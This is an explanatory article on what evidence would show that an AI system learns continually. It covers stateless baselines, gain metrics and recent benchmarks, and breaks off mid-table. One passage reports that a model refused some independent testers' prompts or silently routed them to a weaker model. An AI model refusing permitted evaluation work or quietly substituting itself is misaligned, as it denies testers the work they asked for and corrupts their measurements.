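# What evidence would show that an AI system learns continually?

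## What does a claim of continual learning say?

Continual learning is the ability of a machine learning system to improve from a sequence of experiences while keeping the abilities it had before. Researchers also call it lifelong or incremental learning. People do this without noticing. For example, a new employee learns how an office works over a few months without forgetting how to drive. The large language models behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude do much less of it. After a company trains and releases a model, the model stays the same until the company releases another.

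A developer who says that a system learns continually may mean only that it can recall last week's conversation, or may mean that it can learn a job, almost like a new kind of employee. Even good evidence of recall doesn't show that the system can learn a job. Telling these claims apart requires some knowledge of where a language model stores information.

### Weights, context and notes

A neural network is a large set of simple units joined by connections, each with a number called a weight. The weights start out random, as Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* explains for lay readers, and training adjusts them gradually until the network does something useful. A language model's training begins with pre-training, in which the model processes a vast body of text and, at each point, assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). Training lowers the average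 of −log P, where P is the probability the model gave to the actual next token. A confident wrong guess makes −log P large.

*Beyond Static Models* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a survey of continual learning in language models, describes two further stages. In fine-tuning, developers train the model on instructions paired with good answers. In alignment, they push it towards answers that people prefer. Both stages change the weights again. "Fine-tuning" also refers more generally to any later, smaller round of training on a particular kind of data.

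A model's weights usually stay fixed after release, and telling a chatbot that it did well does not change them. Its behaviour can still change, because its output also depends on the text in its context window, which is the text it can take into account at one time. Several models have context windows of one to two million tokens. Suppose a user rewrites three paragraphs in the house style and the model then drafts the fourth correctly. This is in-context learning, in which text in the window changes the model's behaviour without changing its weights. The effect ends with the session, meaning the interaction within that one context window.

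A system with external memory keeps information between sessions by writing notes, files or database entries and later reading them back into its context window. Transformer points out that when Claude seems to remember a user, the software has fetched stored chat information from a separate database. Claude's weights contain no new information about that person.

### Why new learning damages old

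The obvious alternative to notes is to keep training the weights after release. But this can cause catastrophic forgetting, a large loss of earlier abilities that comes from learning something new. The psychologists Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen reported it in 1989 in networks that were tiny by today's standards, and it still happens in large ones. Transformer mentions some evidence that larger language models forget more.

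Training a network on French can make it worse at arithmetic because it uses the same weights for both. Each training step moves the weights in the direction that lowers the error on the current data. If that data is all French, nothing in the training corrects a step that increases the error on arithmetic.

A learner therefore needs both plasticity, the ability to take in new things, and stability, the ability to keep old ones, but more of one tends to mean less of the other. A network with fixed weights is perfectly stable and has no plasticity. Chen and colleagues sort the classic remedies into three families. Rehearsal mixes stored examples of old tasks into the new training, which requires storage and can conflict with privacy rules. Regularization penalises changes to the weights that old tasks depend on. Architectural methods leave the old weights alone and add new ones for each task,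 which protects old skills well but makes them less useful for learning new ones. These methods reduce the trade-off but don't eliminate it. *Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem* (2026) still lists the tension between stability and plasticity as an open difficulty for any language model that undergoes successive weight updates.

### Five claims in one

In its full form, a claim of continual learning has five parts, and each can be true while another is false.

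- Learning: the system does better after its experience than before, and the experience is the reason.
- Efficiency: it needed only a little experience to get there.
- Unfamiliarity: the domain was new to it, so that earlier training had not already supplied the answers.
- Persistence: the improvement is still there once the conversation has gone.
- Retention: the system can still do what it could do before.

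An invented example shows how they differ. An assistant built on a language model joins a company and answers questions using the company's database, which has grown for fifteen years undocumented. A column named "st2" records whether the customer returned the order. Amounts are in cents before a 2017 migration and in euros after it. No manual or website covers any of this, so the assistant can learn it only by trying queries and being corrected by staff. It answers 40 of 100 test questions correctly in its first week and 80 in its sixth.

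The rise from 40 to 80 may not be due to learning. The staff may have found out how to phrase their questions, or perhaps the assistant could have worked out the columns on its first morning if someone had let it look at the data for an hour.

If the assistant did learn, but all six weeks took place in one very long session, it may be back at 40 once that session ends. Dwarkesh Patel (2025), who interviews AI researchers on the Dwarkesh Podcast, describes a case of this from his own work. He drafts essays with a language model passage by passage. After he has rewritten a few bad paragraphs, its suggestions become good, but it loses that grasp of his taste when the session ends. He also reports that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, would often undo a hard-won optimization after compressing the session into a summary, because the summary left out the reason for the change. These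 are one user's anecdotes, not measurements, but they describe quick learning that doesn't persist.

The company might deal with that by letting the system retrain its own weights every night on the day's queries. What it learned about cents and euros would then persist over the weekend, but by the sixth week the assistant would have lost some retention and would write noticeably worse letters to customers. Robotics researchers have measured a similar split. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) cites results from LIBERO, a benchmark that gives a robot learner tasks in sequence. Plain fine-tuning on one task after another can beat methods designed for lifelong learning at forward transfer, the help that earlier tasks give with later ones. It also retains the earlier tasks less well, so someone who looked only at performance on the newest task would pick fine-tuning despite the greater forgetting.

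Failures of efficiency and unfamiliarity can be harder to notice, because they don't change the final score. If the assistant needed 20,000 corrected queries to reach 80 and a new analyst needs thirty corrections, the assistant has learned, but far less efficiently than the analyst. And if the database is a standard commercial product under an unfamiliar name, its manual may have been in the model's pre-training data.

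### A narrow definition and a broad one

Researchers do not agree that all five parts belong under the name. In the older and narrower usage, continual learning means learning new tasks in sequence without losing the old ones. Shan, Li and Sompolinsky (2026), in *Order parameters and phase transitions of continual learning in deep neural networks*, use it this way when they say that the ability lets animals learn new tasks without erasing prior knowledge. Chen and colleagues put the goal as a formula. For a sequence of tasks 1 to T, find the weights θ that achieve

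$$\min_{\theta} \sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim \mathcal{D}_t}\big[\mathcal{L}(f_\theta(x),\,y)\big]$$

Here $\mathcal{D}_t$ is the data for task t, $f_\theta(x)$ is the model's output for input x, y is the right answer, and $\mathcal{L}$ is the penalty for a wrong one. A single set of weights has to do well on all the tasks in the sum, but the system trains on them one at a time, so forgetting is the central problem under this definition.

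The definition takes the number of training examples for each task as given and does not penalize using a million of them. It requires the inputs of any two tasks to follow different distributions, but photographs from two different shops would meet that condition, so a new task needs to be only slightly unfamiliar. It also doesn't require any of the learning to happen after release. A system could therefore satisfy the definition and still need as much training data as any model today.

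Researchers designed tests to fit the definition. *A Wholistic View of Continual Learning with Deep Neural Networks* (2020) criticized the design of most experiments, in which researchers split a popular dataset into pieces, trained a model on the pieces in order and checked for forgetting. Lampinen (2026) goes further in *What are the real problems of continual learning?*, arguing that the field concentrated on what turned out to be the wrong problems.

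The broad definition concerns deployed agents, meaning language models that act through tools over many steps. *Implications of continual learning for LLM agents*, the opening post of a series on the LessWrong forum, defines an agent as a continual learner if it undergoes persistent updates during deployment. The agent is an effective continual learner to the extent that it updates constantly, learns useful knowledge and capabilities efficiently from those updates, and avoids catastrophic forgetting. Whether an agent undergoes persistent updates is more or less a yes-or-no question, while its effectiveness is a matter of degree. Under this definition, early forms of continual learning already exist, such as the instruction files where coding agents save insights for later sessions.

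The broad definition combines separate problems, which is a fair objection to it. Sample efficiency, the amount a system learns from each example, is its own research subject. *A Domain-Agnostic Approach for Characterization of Lifelong Learning Systems* (2023), which proposes a set of metrics, lists the trade-off between sample-efficient and robust learning separately from the one between stability and plasticity. When one term covers all these problems, it is easy to show that a system does one thing and claim that it does another. The narrow definition covers too little, because a system could meet it and still be useless to the company with the undocumented database. *Continual Learning as Computationally Constrained Reinforcement Learning* takes a position between the two. It calls for accumulating knowledge efficiently over a long life and keeping old knowledge only where it remains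 useful. That last condition seems right. Forgetting calculus does not show that a person cannot learn, and an assistant that still read amounts in cents after the company had converted everything to euros would be making a mistake.

The same system can count as a continual learner under one definition and not the other, so a developer who announces continual learning should say which one they mean. Neither definition explicitly requires that what the system learns be unfamiliar to it. That requirement comes from people's hopes for continual learning, above all the hope for a system that can take up any office job.

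### Where the learning takes place

The definitions specify what the system should achieve but not which part of it changes. In *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories*, Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues distinguish three levels of continual learning by which part changes, and contrast them with a frozen system.

| Level | What changes | How long the change lasts | The assistant and the database |
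|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen | Nothing | No time at all | Treats the hundredth question exactly as it would have treated the first |
| In-context | Text in the context window | Until the session ends | Uses a correction from earlier the same morning |
| Storage-based | An external store | Across sessions | Writes a note about cents and euros and reads it on Monday |
| Parameter-based | The weights, or the structure of the system | Across sessions | Gets the amounts right without a note |

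They also formalize the idea. After turn t of session s, the system has an internal state $z_{s,t}$, which can include the conversation so far, stored memories and the weights. Its answer to an input x is a draw from the distribution $p(\cdot \mid z_{s,t}, x)$. In a frozen system the state never changes, so the same question gets the same distribution of answers in March as in January, whoever asks it. In the other three cases the distribution can shift. A shift shows only that something changed, and it may have changed for the worse.

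Real systems combine the levels. *Physical AI* suggests finding out which one is responsible for an improvement by clearing the context, deleting the records or restoring the old weights, and seeing whether the improvement goes away. Pacchiardi and colleagues exclude one-off fine-tuning that a user starts and new versions that the maker releases from their account of general-purpose systems, because neither is continuous and autonomous adaptation to experience. A model that is better this year than last because its developer trained a successor has not learned continually.

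*Learning on the Job* (2026) tested storage-based learning in agents with frozen weights, using 97 tasks with four trials of each. With no memory, an agent on the model Mistral Large succeeded in 6.4% of trials. Its own stored experience added 3.9 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 0.8 to 7.2. The gain was small, and most trials still failed.

Writers disagree about whether the in-context level counts as continual learning. Pacchiardi and colleagues count it, the LessWrong series counts it as a weaker form, and *Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem* denies that a frozen model with a temporary context is a continual learner. Much of the disagreement is about how long a change has to last and whether stored notes are enough.

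### Why people want to know

Safety testing is one reason the claim matters. *What happens after we solve continual learning?* (2025), a keynote talk, points out that many methods for evaluating and aligning models assume one static base model. Testers examine a model before release and assume the results will hold for every user. If the system keeps learning, copies at different companies drift apart, and the results soon stop being accurate for any of them. Pacchiardi and colleagues imagine a medical system that learns from empathetic conversations and becomes worse at reasoning about patient privacy, though no one intended harm.

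The more prominent argument has been about economics. In *Why I don’t think AGI is right around the corner*, Patel (2025) called continual learning "a huge bottleneck" to artificial general intelligence (AGI). He compared working with a model to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away at the first mistake and giving the next one written instructions. No student would learn to play that way. He argued that people are useful at work mainly because they build up context and learn from their failures, while a model's user is stuck with the abilities it had on the first day. He gave even odds that by 2032 an AI would learn on the job as easily and quickly as a human in any white-collar work.

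Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, responded to that argument in an interview with the Big Technology Podcast (2025), saying there was maybe some evidence that the problem "is not as difficult as it seems". He pointed to longer context windows and to training with an inner loop, in which the agent learns within an episode, and an outer loop, in which it learns across episodes. He also disputed that continual learning is so important, saying that ten million Nobel laureates who could never read a new textbook would still make many breakthroughs in biology. According to Transformer, his colleague Sholto Douglas went further and predicted that continual learning would be solved "in a satisfying way" in 2026.

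Patel and Amodei have both since returned to the subject, and neither has given up his position. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel (2025) asked why laboratories were paying to train models to use web browsers and Excel, skill by skill, if a humanlike learner was close. When the two spoke again on the Dwarkesh Podcast (2026) in February 2026, Amodei now gave a timeline, saying there was a "good chance" of a solution within a year or two. He repeated that most of the economic effect could come without one. Patel still doubted that the world would change much without learning on the job.

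Patel and Amodei were using different standards. Patel's test is whether an AI video editor, after six months, understands his audience and taste as well as a human editor would. Amodei described learning within the context window as a slightly weaker and shorter-lived version of human learning on the job, and he named longer windows as one route to the solution. A system with a very long window might therefore satisfy Amodei and still fail Patel's test. Patel does not expect one announcement to settle the matter. He wrote in his June essay that labs have every incentive to release an innovation early, so a broken first version of continual learning will probably appear before anything that learns as a person does.

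## How can learning be told apart from ability the system already had?

The hypothetical office assistant could have gone from 40 right answers to 80 without learning. The later questions may have been easier, or the model may already have been able to answer them. Or the extra right answers may have come from the company giving it more time to compute each answer.

A high score is weaker evidence of learning than a rising score, because a strong model can do well on its hundredth task without having learned anything from the first ninety-nine. Thomas's *Claude tournait en rond dans Pokémon* describes a comparison with this problem. In November 2026, Anthropic reported on two games of Pokémon Red, each about 10,000 steps long. Claude Sonnet 3.7 wrote 413 memory files and won one badge, while Claude Fable 5, a much newer model, kept ten files and won four. Fable 5 may well take better notes,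 but it is also a far stronger model, and these two games don't show how many badges it would have won without notes.

### Four controls

The most important control is a stateless run. Testers give the same system the same tasks but wipe everything it has accumulated after each task, then compare the result with a stateful run, in which it keeps its experience. Suppose a wiped copy of the assistant answers 75 of the sixth week's questions. Easier questions then account for most of the rise from 40 to 80, and experience for only about five points. The comparison also controls for prior knowledge. If the database's manual was in the model's pre-training data, both copies benefit, so the difference between them stays small.

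The wipe has to be complete, but it must not handicap the copy. A copy that loses the company's standing instructions along with its notes will do badly even if the notes taught the system nothing. Both runs also have to use the same model, which testers cannot always take for granted. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, Claude Fable 5 refused some prompts from independent testers or passed them to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. On one benchmark, ProgramBench, the fallback rate was 100%. If more prompts go to the weaker model in one run than in the other, the difference between the runs no longer measures learning.

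Testers can run several fresh copies of the system through the tasks in different orders and average the results, so that one lucky order has less effect. If the first question happens to reveal the rule about cents and euros, every later question gets easier, and another order might have given a much flatter curve. Shuffling also puts each task early for some copies and late for others, so a rise over time can't come from easy tasks at the end. If the environment changes halfway, the tasks can't be fully shuffled, because questions about the new version have to come after the change.

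A system with memory often does more work than one without, so a fair comparison also requires giving both the same amount of computation. RBC-Ukraine's *Claude навчився "спати", як людина* describes an Anthropic experiment in which Claude used idle time to turn 350,000 internal documents of the company Stainless, about 420 million tokens, into a wiki over 128 passes. Accuracy on 25 hard questions rose from 13% to 48%, but Anthropic's developers acknowledged that such passes take considerable computing resources. Claude with the wiki should be compared with a system that has no wiki but can use the same resources to search the documents once it has the question. A test on a set of merger documents, where Claude reached 87% with a similar knowledge base and 73% with ordinary search, is closer to this comparison, provided both had the same computing resources.

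Testers can have good reasons to give models unequal budgets. Epoch AI, a research institute, tests agents on ten successive playthroughs of a game. The agents keep notes because the software periodically compresses their context. Most models get 250,000 tokens before compression, but Claude's Fable models get more because Epoch found that only they benefit significantly from it. This is a reasonable way to measure how well each model can play, but a Fable model's lead could come partly from the extra text it can keep.

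The last control is an irrelevant history of equal length. A long history can help a model with any database by giving it examples of the answer format and of queries that ran without errors, but it can also distract the model. To account for these effects, testers can give one copy a history as long as the assistant's from an unrelated database, such as a hospital's. Suppose that on the sixth week's questions, a wiped copy gets 60 right, the copy with the hospital history gets 70, and the assistant with its own history gets 80. Ten of the assistant's 20 extra correct answers come from general practice at writing queries. The other ten come from knowing the company's database, and only these support a developer's claim that the system learned it.

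### Gain and normalised gain

The difference between the stateful and stateless runs is called gain. Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Bench*, define it for each task t as

$$g_t = r_t^{\text{stateful}} - r_t^{\text{stateless}}$$

where r is the reward, meaning the system's score on that task. A negative gain means that the system would have done better without its experience.

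Raw gain is unfair to systems that start high, because a system that already scores 0.70 out of 1 can improve by at most 0.30. Asawa and colleagues therefore divide the average gain by this headroom:

$$\hat{g} = \frac{\bar{r}^{\text{stateful}} - \bar{r}^{\text{stateless}}}{r_{\max} - \bar{r}^{\text{stateless}}}$$

Richard Hake had already used the ratio in educational research, applying it in 1998 to a survey of about 6,000 students in introductory physics courses. Two hypothetical systems show how the ratio works.

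| System | Stateless | Stateful | Gain | Headroom | Normalised gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | 0.73 | 0.03 | 0.30 | 10% |
| B | 0.30 | 0.51 | 0.21 | 0.70 | 30% |

System A scores higher and system B learned more. A company that needs the work done today should choose A.

Normalised gain is unreliable when a system already scores near the maximum. A rise from 0.95 to 0.97 is 40% of the possible improvement, but a difference of 0.02 may be due to chance. A weak system can also look good because it has so much left to learn. Asawa (2026) acknowledges this in a talk also titled *Continual Learning Bench*, and so considers gain, reward and cost together.

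### Continual Learning Bench

Asawa and his colleagues built their June 2026 benchmark around this measure, and they include a task only if it meets three criteria. A system new to the task must score well below the maximum, and a better general model must not be able to close that gap through its training alone. The task's parts must share a hidden structure that a system can discover and use in later parts. The environment must also supply feedback that a system can learn from, such as error messages or scores.

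Putting existing test questions in a row isn't enough to meet these criteria. Asawa's example in the talk is AIME, a mathematics competition. Solving problem one probably won't make someone much better at problem two, so a flat score across the competition isn't evidence for or against the ability to learn.

At least two authors checked each task. Two or three experts in the field then spent about two hours each per round of review judging whether the task was realistic, whether knowledge from early parts was useful later, and whether performance would measurably improve. The resulting six tasks contain 301 instances, which are individually scored problems. The last column in the table below gives the normalised gain, calculated from the published totals, of the top-ranked system, Claude Sonnet 4.6 with its whole history in the context window.

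| Task | Instances | What a system can find out | Basis of the score | Normalised gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radio monitoring | 90 | Which channels have transmitters, including silent ones | Overlap with the channels really in use | 24% |
| Bug fixing | 19 | The layout and testing habits of two Python projects | Few steps to a working fix | 23% |
| Cohort studies | 20 | Which traits predict survival in a fictional disease | Closeness to the true survival rates | 7% |
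| Database questions | 40 | The structure and quirks of the data | Few exploratory queries | 25% |
| Poker | 120 | The fixed strategies of three kinds of opponent | Chips won | 3% |
| Sales forecasts | 12 | Growth rates and price effects at a furniture retailer | Closeness of the forecast | 71% |

The database task resembles the invented office. It uses data on 150,000 Amazon products in three categories, deliberately made hard to read. Column names are shortened, so that "vrf" stands for a verified purchase, prices are in cents for electronics but in dollars elsewhere, and there are decoy columns, such as an outdated average rating. The system gets 40 questions and can run up to 15 exploratory queries for each. A correct answer scores 1 minus the fraction of the 15 queries used, and a wrong answer scores 0.

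After question 20 the designers migrate the database. They add a column with updated prices for electronics and leave the old column in place. In another category they split the dates into years and months and delete 30% of the original values. They also add the suffix "legacy" to a table that used to be authoritative and delete some of its rows. Asawa says in the talk that the system is told about the migration and gets feedback when it answers wrongly. It still has to work out which of its knowledge is out of date.

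For nearly all systems, the researchers averaged five stateful runs and shuffled the order within each stage of a task where the task's design allowed. Because of cost, they did only one stateful run of Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, on most tasks. They ran the stateless baseline once for each system and task. They recorded costs but did not equalise computation, and they describe no run with an irrelevant history.

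### Plain context against memory systems

The highest average normalised gain was 25.4%, for Sonnet 4.6 with its full history in context. Much of that came from sales forecasting, where the gain was 71%. The other five tasks averaged about 16%.

Asawa and colleagues conclude that this plain in-context learning beats dedicated memory systems, and their evidence on reward and cost supports this. The plain method took the top two places for reward. ACE, which maintains a playbook of lessons, cost the most, at $62.80 per run, and had a gain of 8.6%. With GPT-5.4, a notepad that the model edits had a gain of 7.8%, compared with 20.1% for plain context. The result is less clear on gain alone. Mem0, which extracts memories automatically and retrieves the most relevant ones, reached 20.2% with GPT-5.4. The programming agent Claude Code reached 23.9% with Sonnet 4.6, too close to the leader for the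 data to separate them.

Asawa suggests, only as an intuition, that a system may become confident in what it has written down and then have trouble revising it when new information arrives. In another talk, *Beyond Static Intelligence* (Asawa, 2026), he points out that medium-length tasks may not have been long enough to expose the limits of plain context. Longer tasks might favour a good memory system.

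Two models playing poker are a real example of systems A and B. Sonnet 4.6 with full context won about 340 big blinds (a forced bet used as the unit of winnings) over 120 hands. When its context was wiped after every hand, it still won 317, or about 93% as much, without learning anything about its opponents. Gemini 3.1 Pro won 76, of which 33 came from experience, compared with about 23 for Sonnet. A ranking by winnings puts Sonnet far ahead, although Gemini gained more from playing.

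Experience can also make a system perform worse. With the notepad, Sonnet 4.6 won 115 big blinds, about 200 fewer than with no memory. The gain was negative in 16 of the 72 combinations of system and task, though many of these losses were small enough to be due to chance.

Asawa and colleagues found that systems often kept early mistaken beliefs even after feedback that their answers were wrong. They also describe a system that overreacted to feedback. It was forecasting sales of king bed frames in New York, judged its prediction too high, and made its five-year forecast flat. After the next score, it judged that forecast too low and predicted growth of about 16% a year. A forecast between the two would have been more sensible. In the cohort studies, a system dismissed 28 of 36 patient groups as belonging to some other study's definitions and gave them all the same survival estimate, although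 it had seen relevant data in earlier studies.

To locate such failures, the researchers split normalised gain into a stability part and a plasticity part. The stability part uses the first instance of each stage, when a system has only experience from earlier stages to draw on, and the plasticity part uses all the others. Sonnet 4.6 with a notepad had the most stable learning overall. ACE and plain GPT-5.4 had almost no stable learning, so they gained mainly from repeated exposure within a stage. The distinction is useful, but the stability part rests on very few instances. Poker has five stages, so only five of its 120 hands count towards stability, and the first of those comes before the system has any experience.

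### When the baseline produces the gain

Gain rises when the stateful score goes up or when the stateless score goes down. In the database task, Asawa and colleagues found that the stateless score often fell to zero while the stateful score stayed above zero. Much of the gain on that task therefore came from failures in the stateless runs, with little visible improvement in the stateful ones.

The scoring rule makes such failures count heavily. Suppose a system with experience answers a question after one query and scores 14/15, or 0.93. If the wiped copy needs three queries, it scores 0.80 and the gain is 0.13. If the wiped copy answers wrongly, it scores 0 and the gain is 0.93, seven times as much. Avoiding a wrong answer can be a benefit of experience, but people who hear that a system learned a database probably expect a steady fall in the number of queries it needs.

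Two systems with similar scores can therefore have different gains. With plain context, Gemini 3 Flash and Sonnet 4.6 both totalled 15.0 points on the 40 database questions, but Gemini's gain was 11.5 and Sonnet's was 8.5 because Gemini did worse when its history was wiped. Gemini benefited more from its history but ended up knowing the database no better than Sonnet did.

Running each baseline only once makes this worse, because language models vary from run to run even on identical tasks. Asawa and colleagues didn't repeat the stateless runs because those runs don't depend on task order. The published uncertainty in each task's gain equals the uncertainty in the stateful score, as though the baseline were exact. In the bug-fixing task, GPT-5.4 had stateless totals between 8.1 and 10.0, depending on the memory system around it. Some of that spread may be due to different instructions, but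 it is as large as most of the gains. Mem0's gain on this task was 3.0, but it would have been 1.7 if measured against plain GPT-5.4's baseline. Doing five stateless runs for every five stateful ones would largely fix the problem.

The bug-fixing task also fits the headroom criterion less well than the others. Its problems come from SWE-bench, an existing benchmark built from public Python projects, so the code may have been in a model's training data. Plain GPT-5.4, without any memory, earned half the maximum score. On radio monitoring, every system whose memory had been wiped scored almost exactly the same, about 22% of the maximum, because general ability can't reveal a transmitter that is silent during the current scan.

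Some of the ceilings are also too high. A perfect score on the database task requires answering every question without any exploratory queries, which is hardly possible when the question asks for a count of records. This slightly lowers the normalised gain of every system.

Asawa and colleagues acknowledge two larger limits. Their sequences contain only 12 to 120 instances, whereas a deployed assistant might handle thousands. They also tested no system that updates its weights, partly because they lacked the computing hardware. The results therefore cover systems that rely on context and notes, and don't indicate how well a system that retrains itself would do.

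### Later results and the Fable models

Snorkel AI's *Continual Learning Bench* leaderboard still listed the same twelve systems in late November 2026, none of them using a Fable model. It had no human baseline, though one was in progress for some tasks. Its averages differed slightly from the paper's. Plain context and Claude Code, both with Sonnet 4.6, shared the top gain of 24.1%. With GPT-5.4, Mem0 had a gain of 22.4% and plain context 18.9%, which weakens the case against memory systems a little further.

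The difference is large for the notepad with GPT-5.4, which gains 15.6% on the leaderboard and 7.8% in the paper. A single task can move a six-task average this much. In the paper's totals, that system is at −48% on the cohort studies, which alone lowers its average by eight points.

The closest thing to a measure of Fable's gain comes from its maker, Anthropic, which had Fable 5 play the card game Slay the Spire. Letting the model keep notes in files improved its performance three times more than it improved Opus 4.8's. Comparing each model with and without memory is the right design, and much better than counting badges, but the ratio doesn't show how much either model improved. If notes raised Opus's score from 20 to 21 and Fable's from 50 to 53, Anthropic's statement would be true even though neither model had learned much.

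### Continual Learning Exam

A larger benchmark, *Continual Learning Exam* (Zhao, Tu and colleagues, 2026), followed in October. More than 50 professionals wrote its 120 tasks from their own work in 12 fields, from law to chip design. Each task is a series of five assignments. Later assignments draw on the results of earlier ones, and an agent must pass each one to unlock the next. In one task, a team uses an old version of a processor design. The agent first lists which later bug fixes affect the team's chips, then diagnoses a faulty counter, adapts the fix to the old design, gets security approval and finally writes notices for customers.

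A submission must satisfy every item on a checklist, which averages 27 items. The researchers tested 17 combinations of a model and a harness, the software that runs the model and keeps its notes. All had frozen weights, went through the 120 ladders in one fixed order, and kept their notes from one ladder to the next. In Trial 1, an agent could submit once per level. In Trial 2, an agent that failed was told which broad category of the checklist it had failed and could revise its work once.

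The best system, Claude Code with Opus 5, passed 42.2% of the 600 levels in Trial 1 and 47.7% in Trial 2, where it finished 28 ladders. Across all 17 systems, the median gain from feedback and revision was 5.3 percentage points.

These figures are compatible with no learning at all. Take an imaginary agent that never learns and passes any level it reaches with probability 0.76. Levels that it never reaches count as failures, as they do in the benchmark. It would complete on average

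$$\frac{0.76 + 0.76^2 + 0.76^3 + 0.76^4 + 0.76^5}{5} \approx 47\%$$

of the levels and finish 25% of the ladders. Opus 5 completed 47.7% and finished 23.3%. Opus 5 may still have learned a good deal along the way, but a completion rate cannot show it.

The pass rate among agents that reach a level looks more promising, but it can rise through selection as well as learning. In Trial 2, the median system passed level 2 on 55% of the ladders where it had passed level 1, and level 5 on 80% of the ladders where it had passed level 4. For example, suppose an agent never learns, and has a 90% chance of passing each level on 60 easy ladders and a 30% chance on 60 hard ones. It would pass level 1 on 60% of all the ladders. Most of the hard ladders would soon drop out, so it would pass level 5 on 89% of the ladders where it got that far. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that selection and experience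 both affect their rates, and note that few cases are left at the top, where the median system reached level 5 on only 14 ladders.

The improvement of 5.3 points also doesn't show that knowledge carries over between tasks. The agent revises the same assignment, so it can correct its report without learning anything that helps with the next one. The improvement may not even come from the feedback, because Trial 2 adds both feedback and a second attempt. An agent with a 50% chance of passing each attempt would pass at least once in two independent attempts 75% of the time, even without feedback. Measuring the value of the feedback would require a third trial with a second attempt and no feedback.

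Revision also takes more computation. Sonnet 5 improved the most, from 27.0% to 40.2%, but used more than twice as many tokens in Trial 2, partly because it reached more levels. Chance also has some effect on the scores, since each trial was a single run. DeepSeek V4 Pro, on the OpenClaw harness, dropped from 11.3% to 10.0% even though it had a second attempt at every level.

Zhao and colleagues don't report the control run that would show whether the system learned or already had the ability. They describe a matched run that returns the harness to its starting state before every ladder and keeps the model, tasks, feedback and budgets the same, and they write that it "would assess the contribution of knowledge retained across tasks". The ladders also come in a fixed order, so a trend across the 120 ladders could come from differences in their difficulty rather than from learning.

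The benchmark already has most of what a test within ladders would need. Testers can start an agent at any level and supply the files that earlier levels would have produced. They could take a fresh copy and one that had worked through levels 1 and 2, start both at level 3 with the same files, and compare them on the ladders that the experienced copy had reached. Any reliable advantage for the experienced copy would come from what it had retained, since both would have the same finished work.

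## How little experience counts as efficient?

Even if a control run shows that the assistant learned the company's database, a buyer will want to know how much experience it needed. Developers often answer with a small number of examples. That number is hard to interpret unless they say what they counted as an example, which could be one question with its answer, an afternoon's work with an analyst, or a paragraph that the model wrote for itself.

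### A ledger of experience

A claim of efficiency should come with a list of everything the system used to reach its score. Suppose the assistant's maker announces that the assistant can learn an undocumented database "from ten examples". The list might look like this.

| Entry | What to count | The assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Real experience | Attempts at real tasks in the new domain | 10 questions about the company's database |
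| Human feedback | Corrections and explanations, and the time they took | 10 corrections of five minutes each |
| Synthetic examples | Training examples that a model makes from the real ones | 5,000 |
| Weight updates | Training steps after release | 200 |
| Inference computation | Computation spent on producing text rather than on training | Writing the 5,000 examples, then the usual amount for each answer |
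| Earlier practice | Training or tuning on similar domains | 200 practice databases, with 10 questions each |

This assistant is efficient with analysts' time, since it needs less than an hour of it. It is much less efficient with computation, because the model writes and studies 500 examples for every real question. That may be worthwhile if computation costs much less than analysts' time. But the synthetic examples can't supply facts that the ten real questions didn't reveal. If none of those questions involved an order from before 2017, the assistant has no way to find out that amounts used to be in cents, and it may train itself on a wrong guess hundreds of times.

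The practice databases are the easiest entry to leave out. They required 2,000 questions, so the total is 2,010 if one company uses the assistant and asks its own ten, but if a thousand companies use it, the practice adds only two questions for each. The benefit of sharing the practice depends on the new databases resembling the old ones. The maker could measure how much the practice contributed by giving the same ten questions to a copy of the assistant that never had it. Earlier training can also be easy to overlook in published methods such as SEAL, which first trains a model to write its own training examples.

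In the earlier example, the new analyst needs thirty corrections and the assistant needs ten. The assistant takes less teaching, but the analyst may still be the more efficient learner if they had worked with only five databases before.

### Three examples and thousands more

*SIEVE* (Asawa, Dimakis and Zaharia, 2026) describes a real method with similar requirements. The method moves written instructions from the context window into a model's weights and, according to the paper, requires "as few as three query examples".

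The method starts with a text, such as a shop's rules for discounts, which a model splits into separate rules. A base model, meaning one that has had only pre-training, picks a group of rules that could apply together. Another model writes a question to which they would apply, using the three examples mainly as a guide to the format. It then goes through all the rules and decides which ones the question really requires. With only those rules in its context window, the model answers the question. Training then adjusts the weights so that the model gives similar answers without seeing the rules. It does this by reducing

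$$\mathcal{L} = \mathrm{KL}\big(p(y \mid q, c)\,\|\,p_\phi(y \mid q)\big)$$

Here q is the question, c is the set of rules that apply, y is the answer, and KL measures how much the probabilities without the rules, $p_\phi$, differ from those with them.

On the shopping task, the model had to price a basket under 30 discount rules. Training on the three examples alone gave 3% accuracy. Training on about 8,000 synthetic questions, with all 30 rules shown whenever the model wrote an answer to learn from, gave 30%. Sieve showed only the relevant rules and reached 36%, well above the same model's accuracy when it could read all the rules during the test.

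Sieve's figure of three is the smallest of the numbers that describe its training. Checking 8,000 questions against 30 rules takes about 240,000 yes-or-no decisions, and the reported training settings imply around 250 weight updates. The model was also given the complete rules, whereas the office assistant must discover how its database works by trial and error. Sieve could help the assistant retain that knowledge, but only after someone had worked it out and written it down.

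The results also vary between models and tasks. Llama 3.1 8B scored 3.4% on the shopping task after Sieve, compared with 4.5% when it had the rules in its context. On translation from Kalamang, a language with very few written resources, Sieve raised the score from 15.9 to 24.5 on a measure of overlap with the correct translation. Asawa and colleagues say in one place that this matches the model with the grammar book in its context, and in another that it falls short. Their main experiments don't test whether the retrained models lost any earlier abilities.

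### Learning curves

Sieve's accuracy rises as the number of synthetic examples grows, but the number of real examples stays at three.

A graph of this kind is a learning curve. It shows the score s(n) on a fixed test after n units of experience. Testers should score a copy of the system at each point and then discard the copy, so that the test itself doesn't become a lesson. They can summarise the curve with two numbers. One is the experience needed to reach a set score τ, and the other is the area under the curve, divided by the total experience N to give an average score:

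$$n_\tau = \min\{n : s(n) \ge \tau\} \qquad\qquad A = \frac{1}{N}\int_0^N s(n)\,dn$$

Two invented systems, C and D, each receive 50 corrections and finish with 80 right answers out of 100.

| Corrections | 0 | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| System C | 40 | 70 | 78 | 80 | 80 | 80 |
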